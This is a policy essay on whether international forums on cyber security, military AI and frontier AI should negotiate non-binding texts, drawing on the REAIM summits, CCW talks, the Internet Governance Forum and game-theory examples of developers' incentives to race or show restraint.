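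The REAIM summits combine open panels with closed government meetings. The first summit, in The Hague, drew about 2,000 people, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). Companies, academics and campaigners took part in about 25 panels, while ministers and officials from 80 states attended the closed meetings, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. The endorsements that people count afterwards are those of states, so the document belongs mainly to governments even though the forum is multistakeholder. Microsoft, by contrast, could sign the Paris Call alongside France.

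| Summit | States attending | States endorsing | Major powers that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 80 | 57 | Russia (not invited), India, Brazil, South Africa |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 96 | 61 | Russia (not invited), China, India, Israel |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 on the day, 45 later | United States, China, Russia, India |

The figures for Seoul come from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024). For A Coruña, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) gives the count on the day. The higher figure comes from the list of names in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), which is undated and has grown since the summit. The United States and China both endorsed the first document, only the United States endorsed the Seoul document, and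 neither endorsed the A Coruña declaration.

Over the same three years the documents became more concrete. In The Hague, the endorsers of the Call to Action mostly recognised issues and saw "a need for a continuation" of discussion (REAIM, 2023). Lee reports in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* that the Seoul document added human control over the use of nuclear weapons and the danger of terrorists using AI to obtain weapons of mass destruction. The A Coruña document (REAIM, 2026) includes audit trails, incident reporting, training before operational use, and a responsible official in each defence ministry.

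The politics of early 2026 probably explain the American refusal to sign the A Coruña text better than detailed provisions such as audit trails do, though one summit is not enough to separate the two. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. But delegates also blamed the bad state of relations between the United States and Europe that winter, and a government that wanted to sign could have done so without changing much. Under the text, states are to "consider" risk assessments and to "encourage" clear chains of command, and they share information only where this is consistent with national security.

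The states also passed over advice they had commissioned. The Dutch foreign minister had announced an expert commission on military AI in The Hague, and it reported in September 2025. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds only two of the commission's five core recommendations in the A Coruña text. The missing three are a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. The A Coruña text also dropped human control of nuclear weapons, which the Seoul document had included.

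Meanwhile, the CCW talks were nearing their own decision. By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including a majority of the treaty's parties. In October, 163 states voted for such negotiations at the General Assembly, while the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against and China was among nine states that abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. But only the CCW's parties could give it a mandate to negotiate, and they needed consensus.

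States met in Geneva from 16 November for a five-yearly review conference. Russia blocked the agenda for the first day because it did not want the European Union, campaign groups and other observers to join the debate. The United States proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), while seven countries led by Brazil and Austria wanted to negotiate a treaty. After talks through the last night, the conference agreed shortly before five on Saturday morning to change one verb. States will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" because Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

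The experts have two years to do this and may recommend that the result become a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the parties had never before agreed to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, and any one of them can still prevent it from becoming law.

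The governments' positions are less clear. WGCU counts France and Germany among at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting, places both among the arms producers that preferred a non-binding agreement, and describes China as open to a new protocol. When a negotiation ends in consensus, governments seldom have to show their position in a vote, so outsiders have to compare such reports.

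### What each kind of body gained and gave up

The forums were much faster. The cyber commission produced its norm in nine months, whereas eleven years passed between the first UN expert group and the eleven norms of 2015. The Netherlands announced the REAIM summit at the General Assembly in 2022 and had 57 endorsements by the following February, when the CCW talks were in their ninth year. The summit moved quickly partly because its hosts could draw on the CCW talks and on principles for military AI that the United States had adopted in 2020 and NATO in 2021.

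On human control, the negotiated text is more precise than the forum's, even though it needs every state's consent. The A Coruña endorsers say that the nature and degree of human involvement should be "appropriate" to the context. Under the CCW group's draft of December 2025, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out on its own, and should make sure that someone can switch it off in time. Military lawyers spent weeks on this wording. The draft gains precision but loses some force, because its outright prohibitions mostly cover weapons that existing law already forbids, such as those that cannot be used lawfully at all.

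In other cases, the forum text contains terms that the negotiators had to drop. Reliability, explainability and traceability all appear in the A Coruña document of February 2026, but all three were gone from the CCW report that September. The United States and Russia could strike words from the CCW report because it required their agreement, but they could not do so with the A Coruña document, which neither endorsed. The most specific text to come out of The Hague was a political declaration that the United States presented on its own. It contained twelve guidelines, and Just Security judged it more ambitious than the joint Call.

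The UN bodies kept the United States, Russia and China in the negotiations throughout, but gave each of them a veto over the wording. The forums lost some of these states, including, after The Hague, those with the most advanced military AI. Companies had a larger role in the forums. They signed the Paris Call and spoke at REAIM, whereas in the cyber Mechanism and at the CCW conference states used procedure to keep outsiders away from the discussion.

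The two tracks are connected because governments take ideas from forums into negotiations. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, which RSIS sees as a way of bringing ideas from the summits to states that had stayed away. The second resolution called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. In the cyber case, the commission's wording reached the UN because a government that had supported the commission also had a seat in the negotiation. Both texts needed a sponsor with the right to propose amendments. The summits also refer to UN work, and the A Coruña endorsers take note of the CCW talks and the two resolutions.

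This comparison rests on only two cases, which differ in important ways. Private companies own and run most of the internet, so a cyber norm should include them. Armies buy their weapons in secret and have less need for software companies to sign an agreement. The Paris Call came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the REAIM summits came after it, and DW reports that Russia was not invited to the Seoul summit because of the invasion. Both forums also began when formal negotiations were in trouble. France launched the Paris Call after the cyber talks collapsed in 2017, and the Netherlands and South Korea launched REAIM when the weapons talks had produced little. Comparing their speed therefore means comparing new forums with negotiations that had already stalled.

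The Global Commission, the Paris Call and REAIM all produced texts. Neither case includes a forum on the same subject that met for years, adopted no text and had its influence measured. The comparison therefore covers two ways of writing a text but does not test the option of writing none, which may be the most important gap for anyone planning a forum.

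## What does negotiating a text cost a forum?

Neither the cyber talks nor the military AI summits show what a discussion forum would lose if it began to negotiate. People who want such forums to stick to discussion warn of four problems: participants stop speaking freely, the text is weak, refusals to sign overshadow the meeting, and the text claims an agreement that nobody had the authority to give.

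### Candour

The candour argument assumes that people defend the positions they already hold when they expect to be held to the wording, and that exploring a hard problem means saying things they may withdraw minutes later. If both assumptions are true, a forum that negotiates a text gives up the open discussion it was set up to provide.

Defenders of the Internet Governance Forum have long argued that people speak more openly when they don't have to negotiate a text. In *Understanding the Long-Term Value of the IGF* (CircleID, 2014), Joe Alhadeff of the International Chamber of Commerce wrote that negotiation brings "inevitable defensive positioning." Markus Kummer, a veteran of the forum, thinks people speak freely and try out ideas there because nobody presses them to negotiate, according to the IETF's *Internet Governance Forum (IGF) 2016* (2017). The DNS Research Federation also counts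 candid conversation without negotiated outcomes among the forum's strengths. These people know the forum well, but Alhadeff and Kummer give only their impressions and don't compare it with a similar meeting that did negotiate.

One worry about negotiating a text is that participants who would otherwise argue start to bargain. As scholars use the terms, arguing means giving reasons that others can check against something they all accept, such as a treaty or a scientific finding, and bargaining means trading demands, promises and threats. Jon Elster applied this distinction to the drafting of constitutions in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000). In *Let's Argue!* (2000), Thomas Risse treats arguing as a distinct way for states to deal with each other, alongside pursuing interests and following norms.

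Ulbert, Risse and Müller (2004), in *Arguing and Bargaining in Multilateral Negotiations*, looked for arguing and bargaining in negotiations on land mines, child labour, nuclear non-proliferation, climate change and the International Criminal Court. They rarely found either in a pure form. Diplomats who arrived with instructions still had to give reasons, because a delegate who only repeats a position may keep a veto but won't shape the text. In several cases, more powerful governments moved towards arguments that weaker ones had made. So people don't always stop listening once drafting starts. The evidence is incomplete, though, because written records of the talks existed for only about half the cases, and many of the diplomats interviewed could not remember who had argued what.

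Researchers have more evidence on whether people deliberate better in private. Ulbert and colleagues report Elster's view that an audience has a civilising effect because few people will defend plain self-interest in public. David Stasavage's *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004) formally models the opposite danger, that a negotiator under observation will take an uncompromising line to impress people at home and so risk losing the deal. Ulbert and colleagues could neither confirm nor refute either view. In the International Criminal Court talks, closed meetings did little to bring delegates together, and arguments had more influence when an interested public was watching. Elsewhere, small groups finished the disputed passages in private, but the researchers usually couldn't find out whether persuasion or bargaining had settled them.

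The cleanest test comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. The committee had taped its meetings since the 1970s, but members believed that staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993 the chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had kept transcripts, and the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them, with a five-year delay for new meetings. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that members became more reluctant to voice disagreement afterwards.

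Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to sort the same transcripts by topic. After 1993 the meetings became more scripted and less interactive. Because the economy was changing too, the three compared newer members, who had more reputation to build, with experienced ones. In the policy debate, the newcomers interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. But in the earlier discussion of the economy, for which members prepare, the newcomers used more figures and covered more topics. Their colleagues, particularly Greenspan, also took up their topics more than before. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as the pressure to conform.

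Negotiators can also move frank discussion out of formal meetings. Kleine and Huntington (2024), in *Negotiating with your mouth full*, examined three decades of meetings in the Council of the European Union, where national ministers negotiate. Ministers increasingly used breaks without minutes, especially lunch, and often discussed controversial subjects during them. They relied on these breaks more when formal meetings were more open and when they feared Eurosceptic opposition at home. The breaks allow frank discussion, but only among the people who attend them. In *Political publicity, political secrecy, public deliberation*, Pitseys studied Belgium's state reform of 2010 and 2011 and argues that publicity can harm deliberation, but that nobody can prove it does more harm than secrecy.

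Most of this evidence is about publicity rather than drafting. The Internet Governance Forum publishes transcripts and videos of its sessions, so its participants already face the publicity that made central bankers more cautious, even though they don't negotiate a text. A drafting group can work in private. The claim that drafting itself makes people defensive still depends mainly on testimony like Alhadeff's and Kummer's. An organiser could test it fairly easily by asking half of a meeting's working groups to agree on a page of text and comparing how many people changed their minds in each half.

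The best reply to the candour argument is that a forum can protect exploratory talk and still negotiate a text. A chair can circulate a non-paper, an unofficial document that commits nobody, and ask each delegation which options it could live with. European leaders use private "confession talks" to explore compromises without abandoning their official positions. Kummer also mentions that some governments stay away from the Internet Governance Forum because it does not negotiate and they don't think it serious enough. Free discussion there is less useful if those governments need to hear it.

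The timing of drafting probably matters too. Ulbert and colleagues expected people to be more open to persuasion when they were unsure about a problem and about their own interests. They found plenty of room for outsiders who could supply knowledge in the cases where the main parties lacked it. If the candour argument is right, drafting does the most damage early in a technology's life, before governments have settled on positions to defend.

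### Weak content

Under the law of the least ambitious programme, which the political scientist Arild Underdal named in a 1980 study of fisheries in the north-east Atlantic, negotiating parties can agree only on "measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), set out the premises this follows from. Every significant party must consent to a decision. Each party judges a proposal by its expected consequences, and cares only about its own gains and losses. The parties also consider the proposal on its own merits, without trading it against something else.

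An invented example shows how large this loss can be. Five parties, A to E, are negotiating a text on frontier AI. On a scale of strength, the strongest text each will accept is 8 for A, 7 for B, 6 for C, 3 for D and 2 for E. A and B each hold 5 per cent of frontier development, D holds 10 per cent, and C and E each hold 40 per cent. A rough measure of what a text achieves is its strength multiplied by the share of development it covers.

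| Who accepts the text | Strongest text they all accept | Share of development | Strength × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 2 | 100% | 2.0 |
| A, B, C and D | 3 | 60% | 1.8 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 50% | 3.0 |
| A and B | 7 | 10% | 0.7 |

Letting E, the most reluctant party, leave makes the result slightly worse, because the text becomes half as strong again but loses 40 per cent of the field. E's departure would improve the result only if D accepted a strength of at least 3.4. If D leaves too, the strength doubles from 3 to 6 while the text loses only another 10 per cent of the field, and the result is better than under unanimity. If C then leaves, almost nothing remains, however strict A and B are with themselves. The result therefore depends on who leaves, and a host who knows only that two of the five refused to sign can't tell whether the text gained or lost.

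Underdal later limited the law to "pivotal" parties, those an agreement requires. In the example, C is pivotal but E is not, provided that D also leaves.

Opt-outs change the total. Suppose all five sign a text of strength 6, but D may opt out of everything above 3 and E of everything above 2. A, B and C contribute 3.0, D adds 0.3 and E adds 0.8, for a total of 4.1. The others could instead make a side deal, offering E something it wants in return for accepting a stronger text. If E accepts 3, all five can sign at that strength, for a total of 3.0. If E accepts 6 and D doesn't sign, the total is 5.4, the highest so far, though A, B and C may be unwilling to give E what it would want in return.

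The example depends on C being willing to go further than E, its equal in the field. Underdal assumes that each party cares only about its own gains and losses, which rules out rivalry, but two leading developers of frontier AI, or the governments behind them, are likely to watch each other closely. If C demands the same opt-out as E, the total falls from 4.1 to 2.5. If C refuses any text stronger than the one E accepts, a text among A, B and C achieves only 1.0, and the weak text that all five can sign is better.

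Multiplying strictness by coverage assumes that a strict text covering half the field is equal to one half as strict that covers everyone. If a single careless developer could do most of the harm, coverage should count for more. Hovi and Sprinz similarly note that it may be unclear whether an agreement on more issues is more or less ambitious than one with stricter rules.

They also give several reasons why the law does not always hold. Many bodies can vote, although they do so less often than their rules suggest. In a database of international environmental regimes, unanimity or consensus made up 47 per cent of the decision rules on paper but 79 per cent of those in use. A right to opt out or file an objection made up 7 per cent of the rules in use. A reluctant government can also lose its allies. During negotiations in the 1980s on a European directive on large power plants, other states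 compensated Britain's partners until Britain stood alone. Britain then gave way, even though the rule was unanimity.

The order in which a chair puts proposals can also affect which one is agreed. Suppose a keen party and a reluctant one would both prefer either of two drafts to no agreement. If the chair offers the strong draft first, the reluctant party can reject it, knowing that the keen one will then accept the weak draft rather than nothing. If the weak draft comes first, the keen party can reject it, and the reluctant one will accept the strong draft. This works only if each draft is offered once and neither party can credibly threaten to walk out. Chairs seldom have that much control, but one who holds the last draft before a deadline has some.

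A consensus rule also protects a text once it has been agreed. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once the Council had imposed them, any permanent member could block their removal. Non-binding texts can gain similar protection. The cyber norms of 2015 survived the collapse of the next round of talks, and Ulbert and colleagues found it almost impossible for diplomats in established institutions to argue against norms their governments had already accepted. A weak first text may therefore be worth having, because opponents will struggle to weaken it further.

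That protection depends on the next meeting starting from the old text. The military AI summits produced a new document each time, and the mention of human control of nuclear weapons was eventually left out. A series of AI summits that drafts a new declaration under each host risks losing earlier language in the same way.

### Visible division

When a host opens a text for signature, journalists count the names, and a refusal can become the main news of the meeting, as it did in Paris in 2025. A government that has refused in public may find it embarrassing to change its mind. If there had been nothing to sign, the same governments could have disagreed without a public tally. Critics conclude that a text can leave participants further apart than when they arrived.

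The part about embarrassment fits Stasavage's model, in which an audience rewards an uncompromising line. On AI, the United States refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi a year later, while on military AI it agreed first and refused later. These decisions are too few to show whether refusing once makes a government more likely to refuse again, and changing relations between the governments may also have influenced them.

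In reply, supporters of texts can say that the division existed anyway and that a refusal makes it public. Other governments learn where a state's limits are, and they learn much more if the state explains them. During the talks on the International Labour Organization's child labour convention, a US delegate said publicly that the delegation opposed certain wording on child soldiers, and was pressing others to do the same, because the US Senate might reject the whole convention over it. The others could then weigh the wording they wanted against the chance of American ratification.

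Signatories' reasons are useful too. Ulbert and colleagues suggest that when parties give the same reasons for supporting an agreement, they have probably persuaded one another, whereas different reasons point to a compromise. A host could ask every government for a paragraph explaining why it did or did not sign. This would take little effort, and readers would learn more from the explanations than from a count of signatures.

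Open disagreement can even help a text to pass. In the International Criminal Court negotiations, the US delegation behaved inconsistently, lost the other delegations' trust and became isolated. Many observers saw this as one of the main reasons why states unexpectedly adopted the court's statute. It is less certain that this was a success, because the statute lacked the support of a very powerful state.

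### Mandate

A government can consent on behalf of people who voted against it, because international law treats it as acting for the whole state. Nobody has a comparable right to consent for "civil society" or "industry". A campaign group can speak at most for its members, and a trade association for its member firms. A declaration that reports the agreement of "all stakeholders" therefore claims consent that no one in the room had the authority to give.

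Groups outside government have not always wanted to help negotiate an agreed text. A contributor to *The Working Group on Internet Governance* recalls that at the UN's large summits these groups remained advocates rather than consensus seekers, while governments kept control of the outcome. That is reasonable for a campaign group, whose supporters expect it to press a case. Expert bodies have a different reason for caution. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, persuades people partly because they regard it as neutral, and it could lose some of that authority by joining in a political bargain.

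The strongest reply to the mandate problem is that nobody needs to consent for a whole sector. An organisation can sign in its own name, as Microsoft did with the Paris Call, and the text can list who accepted it. The problem is smallest when signatories make promises about their own conduct, since a company can commit to testing its own models without asking the rest of the industry. The problem returns when a text presents the views of a whole "community" or tells governments what to do, because its authority then depends on how many people the signatories speak for.

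Governments' consent is also less firm than the argument assumes. The American delegate in the child labour talks could agree to wording in Geneva, but the Senate could still reject it. Ulbert and colleagues describe negotiators who change their minds abroad and then have to persuade their own governments and voters. A state's signature, like a company's, is often a promise to try to persuade others.

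Listing the signatories has its own weakness, because readers tend to count names. In the invented example, A and B are two of the five parties but account for only a tenth of frontier development. A pledge with three hundred signatures may lack those of the two laboratories that matter most. When many civil society groups endorse a text, readers may also overlook the groups that could not afford to attend.

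The Internet Governance Forum is still debating how far to go towards negotiated texts. In *Beyond permanence*, Cassa and Esterhuysen (2026) report on an online discussion held in April 2026. They want the forum to remain a place without negotiation. Craig Stanley-Adamson, a British official, asked for clearer outcomes that others can act on, but no formal decisions or recommendations. Jordan Carter, from the organisation that runs Australia's .au domain, suggested a trial in which participants could opt in to developing recommendations on one or two topics a year. That would avoid speaking for people who had chosen not to take part. But Carter would have the forum's advisory group and secretariat lead in turning the contributions into recommendations, and someone would still have to decide in whose name to publish them.

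## What can a non-binding text achieve?

Negotiating a text is worth the effort only if somebody acts differently as a result. A text without legal force can affect conduct only through its readers' expectations. The strength of that effect depends largely on whether the parties are tempted to break what they agreed.

Finnemore and Hollis (2016), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, complain that diplomats working on cyber security argue over the content of norms and give little thought to how they will work. They define a norm as a shared expectation about how members of a particular group should behave. They think that simply announcing a norm is unlikely to have the desired effect, and that failure may even be the most common outcome. Promoters have to follow up with incentives, persuasion or socialisation, meaning the pressure people feel to meet the expectations of a group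 they want to belong to.

### When the parties only need to match

Suppose two AI developers must each choose between two equally good formats for reporting safety incidents, without contacting each other. Each gains 3 if they choose the same format, because they can then compare reports, and 0 if they don't. They will match about half the time, for an average gain of 1.5. A text that names one format raises the gain to 3. Nobody has to enforce it, since a developer that switches alone drops from 3 to 0. Game theorists call the named option a focal point.

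The text still works if the two developers disagree about which format is better. Suppose format A gives the first developer a payoff of 4 and the second only 2. The second prefers format B, but it will use A once the choice is settled, because it gets 0 if the two use different formats.

Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, give four reasons why states use soft law, and consider the first, coordination, the least significant. Their example is the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, an agreement among 27 maritime authorities that harmonises ship inspections. States may prefer a non-binding text for such purposes because lower-ranking officials who know the subject can conclude it without the approvals that a treaty needs.

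In a pure coordination problem, though, any way of picking the focal point works equally well. The International Olympic Committee, a non-state body, chooses the host city, and the losing cities don't stage rival games. A forum's chair could similarly name a reporting format without negotiation. Bargaining becomes useful when the parties want different formats, and Guzman and Meyer think an explicit agreement may then be necessary.

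A common vocabulary, like a common format, lets people compare what they report, for example when they all use "incident" in the same sense. But the choice of words also affects what people think should be done. According to Finnemore and Hollis, whoever first frames a problem gains an advantage, because frames are hard to dislodge. In the 1990s, campaigners persuaded governments and the public to see land mines, until then regarded as ordinary defensive equipment, as indiscriminate weapons that went on killing for years after a war, and a treaty banning them followed.

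People can also agree on a practice without agreeing on the reasons for it. For example, software companies support responsible disclosure of security flaws because it protects their profits, while some researchers want the bounty, governments want secure systems, and users want privacy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. A forum whose participants disagree about the purpose of AI policy could still agree on incident reports.

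### When each party gains by breaking its word

Now suppose the two developers are racing to build a more powerful system, and each can either hold back for safety or press ahead. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains 1 by racing, whatever B does: it gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back. Signing a declaration in favour of restraint doesn't change these payoffs, so they still race.

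A public promise can change the payoffs if breaking it damages a side's reputation. Let r be the loss of reputation when others notice a breach, and p the probability that they notice. A's expected payoff from racing is then 4 − p × r if B holds back and 1 − p × r if B races. Restraint is better in the first case when 3 > 4 − p × r, and in the second when 0 > 1 − p × r. Both conditions reduce to p × r > 1, so above that threshold restraint is the better choice whatever the other side does. If r is 2, a breach must have a better than even chance of being noticed. If the chance is only one in ten, r must exceed 10, which is two and a half times the largest payoff in the game.

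This assumes that A loses as much reputation for racing after B as for racing first. But onlookers may excuse a party whose rival is already racing. If they do, each party's best reply is to match the other, and the race becomes a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, one where both race and one where both show restraint. A text can then help by giving each side a reason to expect restraint from the other.

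Repeated interaction can also sustain restraint without a binding agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear arms in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. As Guzman and Meyer recount, President Reagan still promised to respect its limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and both sides followed them for several years. In the numbers used here, a party that breaks such a deal gains 1 immediately, but gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round if the other side never holds back again. If breaches are always seen, this loss is enough to keep both sides restrained as long as each round matters more than a third as much as the one before. It does not deter a developer that expects the first to reach some capability to win for good, because that developer expects no later rounds. Reciprocity is also weaker in large groups. When one small country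 breaks a big environmental agreement, the others are unlikely to stop complying in response.

A treaty raises the reputational penalty for breaking a promise. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that treaties make promises more credible by staking a country's reputation on them, while informal agreements are useful precisely because their status is more ambiguous. Guzman and Meyer explain why governments might want the weaker promise. A state that breaks a treaty loses the trust of other states in general, but this benefits nobody and doesn't compensate the injured party, so the heavier penalty is worth having only if it prevents breaches.

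Setting r at 1.5 for a non-binding pledge and 4 for a treaty represents their argument in the race. The middle columns show p × r, which must exceed 1.

| Chance that a breach is noticed | Pledge | Treaty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 | 3.2 | Both work, so the treaty adds nothing |
| 50% | 0.75 | 2.0 | Only the treaty works |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.8 | Neither works, and the treaty costs the parties more |

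Legal force changes the outcome only in the middle row. Even there, the parties could get the same result from a pledge by raising the chance of detection from 50 to 70 per cent, which brings p × r to 1.05.

### Exact wording and visible conduct

A breach is noticed only if somebody sees the conduct and recognises that it breaks the text. Suppose outsiders have an 80 per cent chance of seeing what a developer did. If the wording is so vague that they would call it a breach only 40 per cent of the time, p is 0.32 and r must exceed 3.1. If clearer wording raises that 40 per cent to 90, p rises to 0.72 and r need only exceed 1.4. But clear wording can't compensate for secrecy. If outsiders have only a 10 per cent chance of seeing the conduct, r must exceed 11 even with the clearer text.

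Guzman and Meyer think that reputation deters too few breaches because third parties often can't observe what happened, and the injured side can't prove it without a neutral adjudicator.

A text can be precise and have a monitor without being legally binding. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two scholars of international institutions, grade agreements separately on obligation, precision and delegation (giving a third party the power to interpret and apply the agreement). *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) adopts this scheme and summarises their view that states tend to choose hard law, which is binding, precise and backed by a third party, when cooperation would bring large benefits and cheating would be tempting and harmful to the others. Abbott and Snidal find that soft law is sometimes a "way station" to something harder but is often preferable in itself. By their reasoning,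 the race calls for hard law and the reporting format does not.

Finnemore and Hollis distinguish rules, which tell people in advance exactly what to do, from standards, under which someone judges afterwards whether conduct was, for example, "reasonable". Rules can become unworkable as circumstances change, so precision has a drawback when a technology is changing fast. Standards last longer, but people have trouble applying them to themselves when nobody else enforces them. For frontier AI, a text could sensibly make the procedure exact and leave the technical content open. Outsiders can check whether a developer kept a promise to publish test results within thirty days of a release, however capable the model is. A shared reporting format, which is easy to agree on, would also make breaches of such promises easier to notice.

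Penalties that go beyond damage to reputation can backfire. Finnemore and Hollis cite an experiment at an Israeli day-care centre that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, because they treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. Day care is very different from arms control, but a fixed fee for missing a safety deadline could plausibly have the same effect on a rich company.

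### Support for insiders and drafts for later law

The games treat each government or company as a single decision-maker, but officials and employees argue among themselves. Those who already want to act can cite a promise that their minister or chief executive has made. They can also write it into procedures and training, so that people keep following it after the original pressure has gone. Guzman and Meyer note that competition regulators in different countries often sign non-binding memoranda with one another, mostly on sharing information and generally without formal approval from their governments. These examples make it plausible that a text can help one side of an internal argument, but they don't establish how often it changes the outcome.

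A treaty gives campaigners and officials more leverage over a reluctant government than a political commitment does, because it often leads to domestic legislation. It also has to survive domestic opposition before ratification, which Finnemore and Hollis see as one reason treaties are more credible. Governments can agree on a political commitment faster because they don't have to overcome that opposition first, but they still face the same opponents when they carry it out.

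Later lawmakers can use a non-binding text as a draft, as the European Union did with the cyber commission's wording on the public core of the internet. States can also use one to spell out a binding rule that is too vague to apply. For example, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars states from helping others to acquire nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 45 member states when Guzman and Meyer wrote, issues non-binding guidelines on what its members may export.

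Those guidelines also show how a powerful government can change a non-binding text by breaking it. They ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. The United States negotiated a deal for such trade anyway in 2005 and 2006, and the group accepted it in September 2008 despite substantial criticism from members. Guzman and Meyer see an advantage in this, because a leading state can update an outdated rule without renegotiating it with everyone. They accept that the low penalty for breaking such rules also encourages plain cheating, and that other states may end up worse off. On frontier AI, the governments best placed to change rules this way are those whose companies lead its development.

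### An understanding without a text

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.

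Without a text, it is hard to establish even what Trump and Xi agreed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A decision to fire on a single vehicle falls under the first description but perhaps not the second. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

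Unwritten agreements can hold. An informal bargain ended the Cuban missile crisis, and Lipson calls informal agreements, including simple oral deals, the most common form of international cooperation. But American aircraft could photograph the Soviet missiles leaving Cuba, whereas no photograph can show whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. Putting an agreement about such decisions in writing would define what counts as a breach without making breaches observable.

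Two years earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi left a better record. After they met in Lima in November 2024, the White House stated that both had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that an official Chinese summary echoed the point. Compliance is just as hard to check from outside, but anyone can quote the statement to a later president. Finnemore and Hollis point out that people cannot absorb a norm they don't know about. The two governments may have given their own officers more detail in private, which could guide those officers but not a third country's army, and outsiders couldn't use it to criticise either side.

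### Weak texts and insincere signatures

Critics often object that governments adopt non-binding texts in place of something stronger. Shaffer and Pollack argue that governments unhappy with a binding rule sometimes also promote a non-binding one to undermine it. They expect this mainly when powerful states disagree about who should gain and several institutions deal with the same subject, as in the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. When powerful states agree, binding and non-binding texts are more likely to build on each other. The US proposal for non-binding guidelines on autonomous weapons, made while other states were seeking a treaty, fits the pattern of using a non-binding text to undermine a binding one.

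A weak text can't have replaced a treaty if no treaty was possible. Guzman and Meyer also share the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's view that governments will often concede more in substance if a promise is not binding, so a non-binding text can sometimes change conduct more than a treaty would. The objection is more serious when someone could have acted alone, for example when a parliament shelves a bill because ministers have just signed a declaration. To test it, researchers would have to look at bills and draft treaties that were already in progress when the declaration appeared.

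Many governments sign promises they never mean to keep, as critics also suspect, but those promises can still matter. The Soviet Union was insincere when it accepted human rights commitments in the Helsinki Accords of 1975, but campaigners used its signature to press for change. The group they founded, Helsinki Watch, later became Human Rights Watch. Finnemore and Hollis argue that charges of hypocrisy can push an insincere signatory towards compliance over time. Helsinki is a favourable example, though, because scholars have less reason to write about insincere pledges that led nowhere. The Soviet case also took more than a decade, which is a long time in AI.

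The pledge that China and the United States made in September 2015 not to steal commercial secrets by hacking is a harder test. The United States had charged five members of the Chinese military with hacking in May 2014 and had publicly threatened sanctions. After the pledge, Britain and Germany opened their own talks with China, and the G20 endorsed the norm that November. By early 2016, experts disagreed about whether China had stopped, and Finnemore and Hollis leave the question open. Even if China did cut back, the pledge was not the only cause. The American threats made a breach riskier for China, while the pledge gave other governments a public standard to adopt. Since hackers try to hide what they do, the chance of detecting a breach was probably low throughout.

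### How often governments keep such promises

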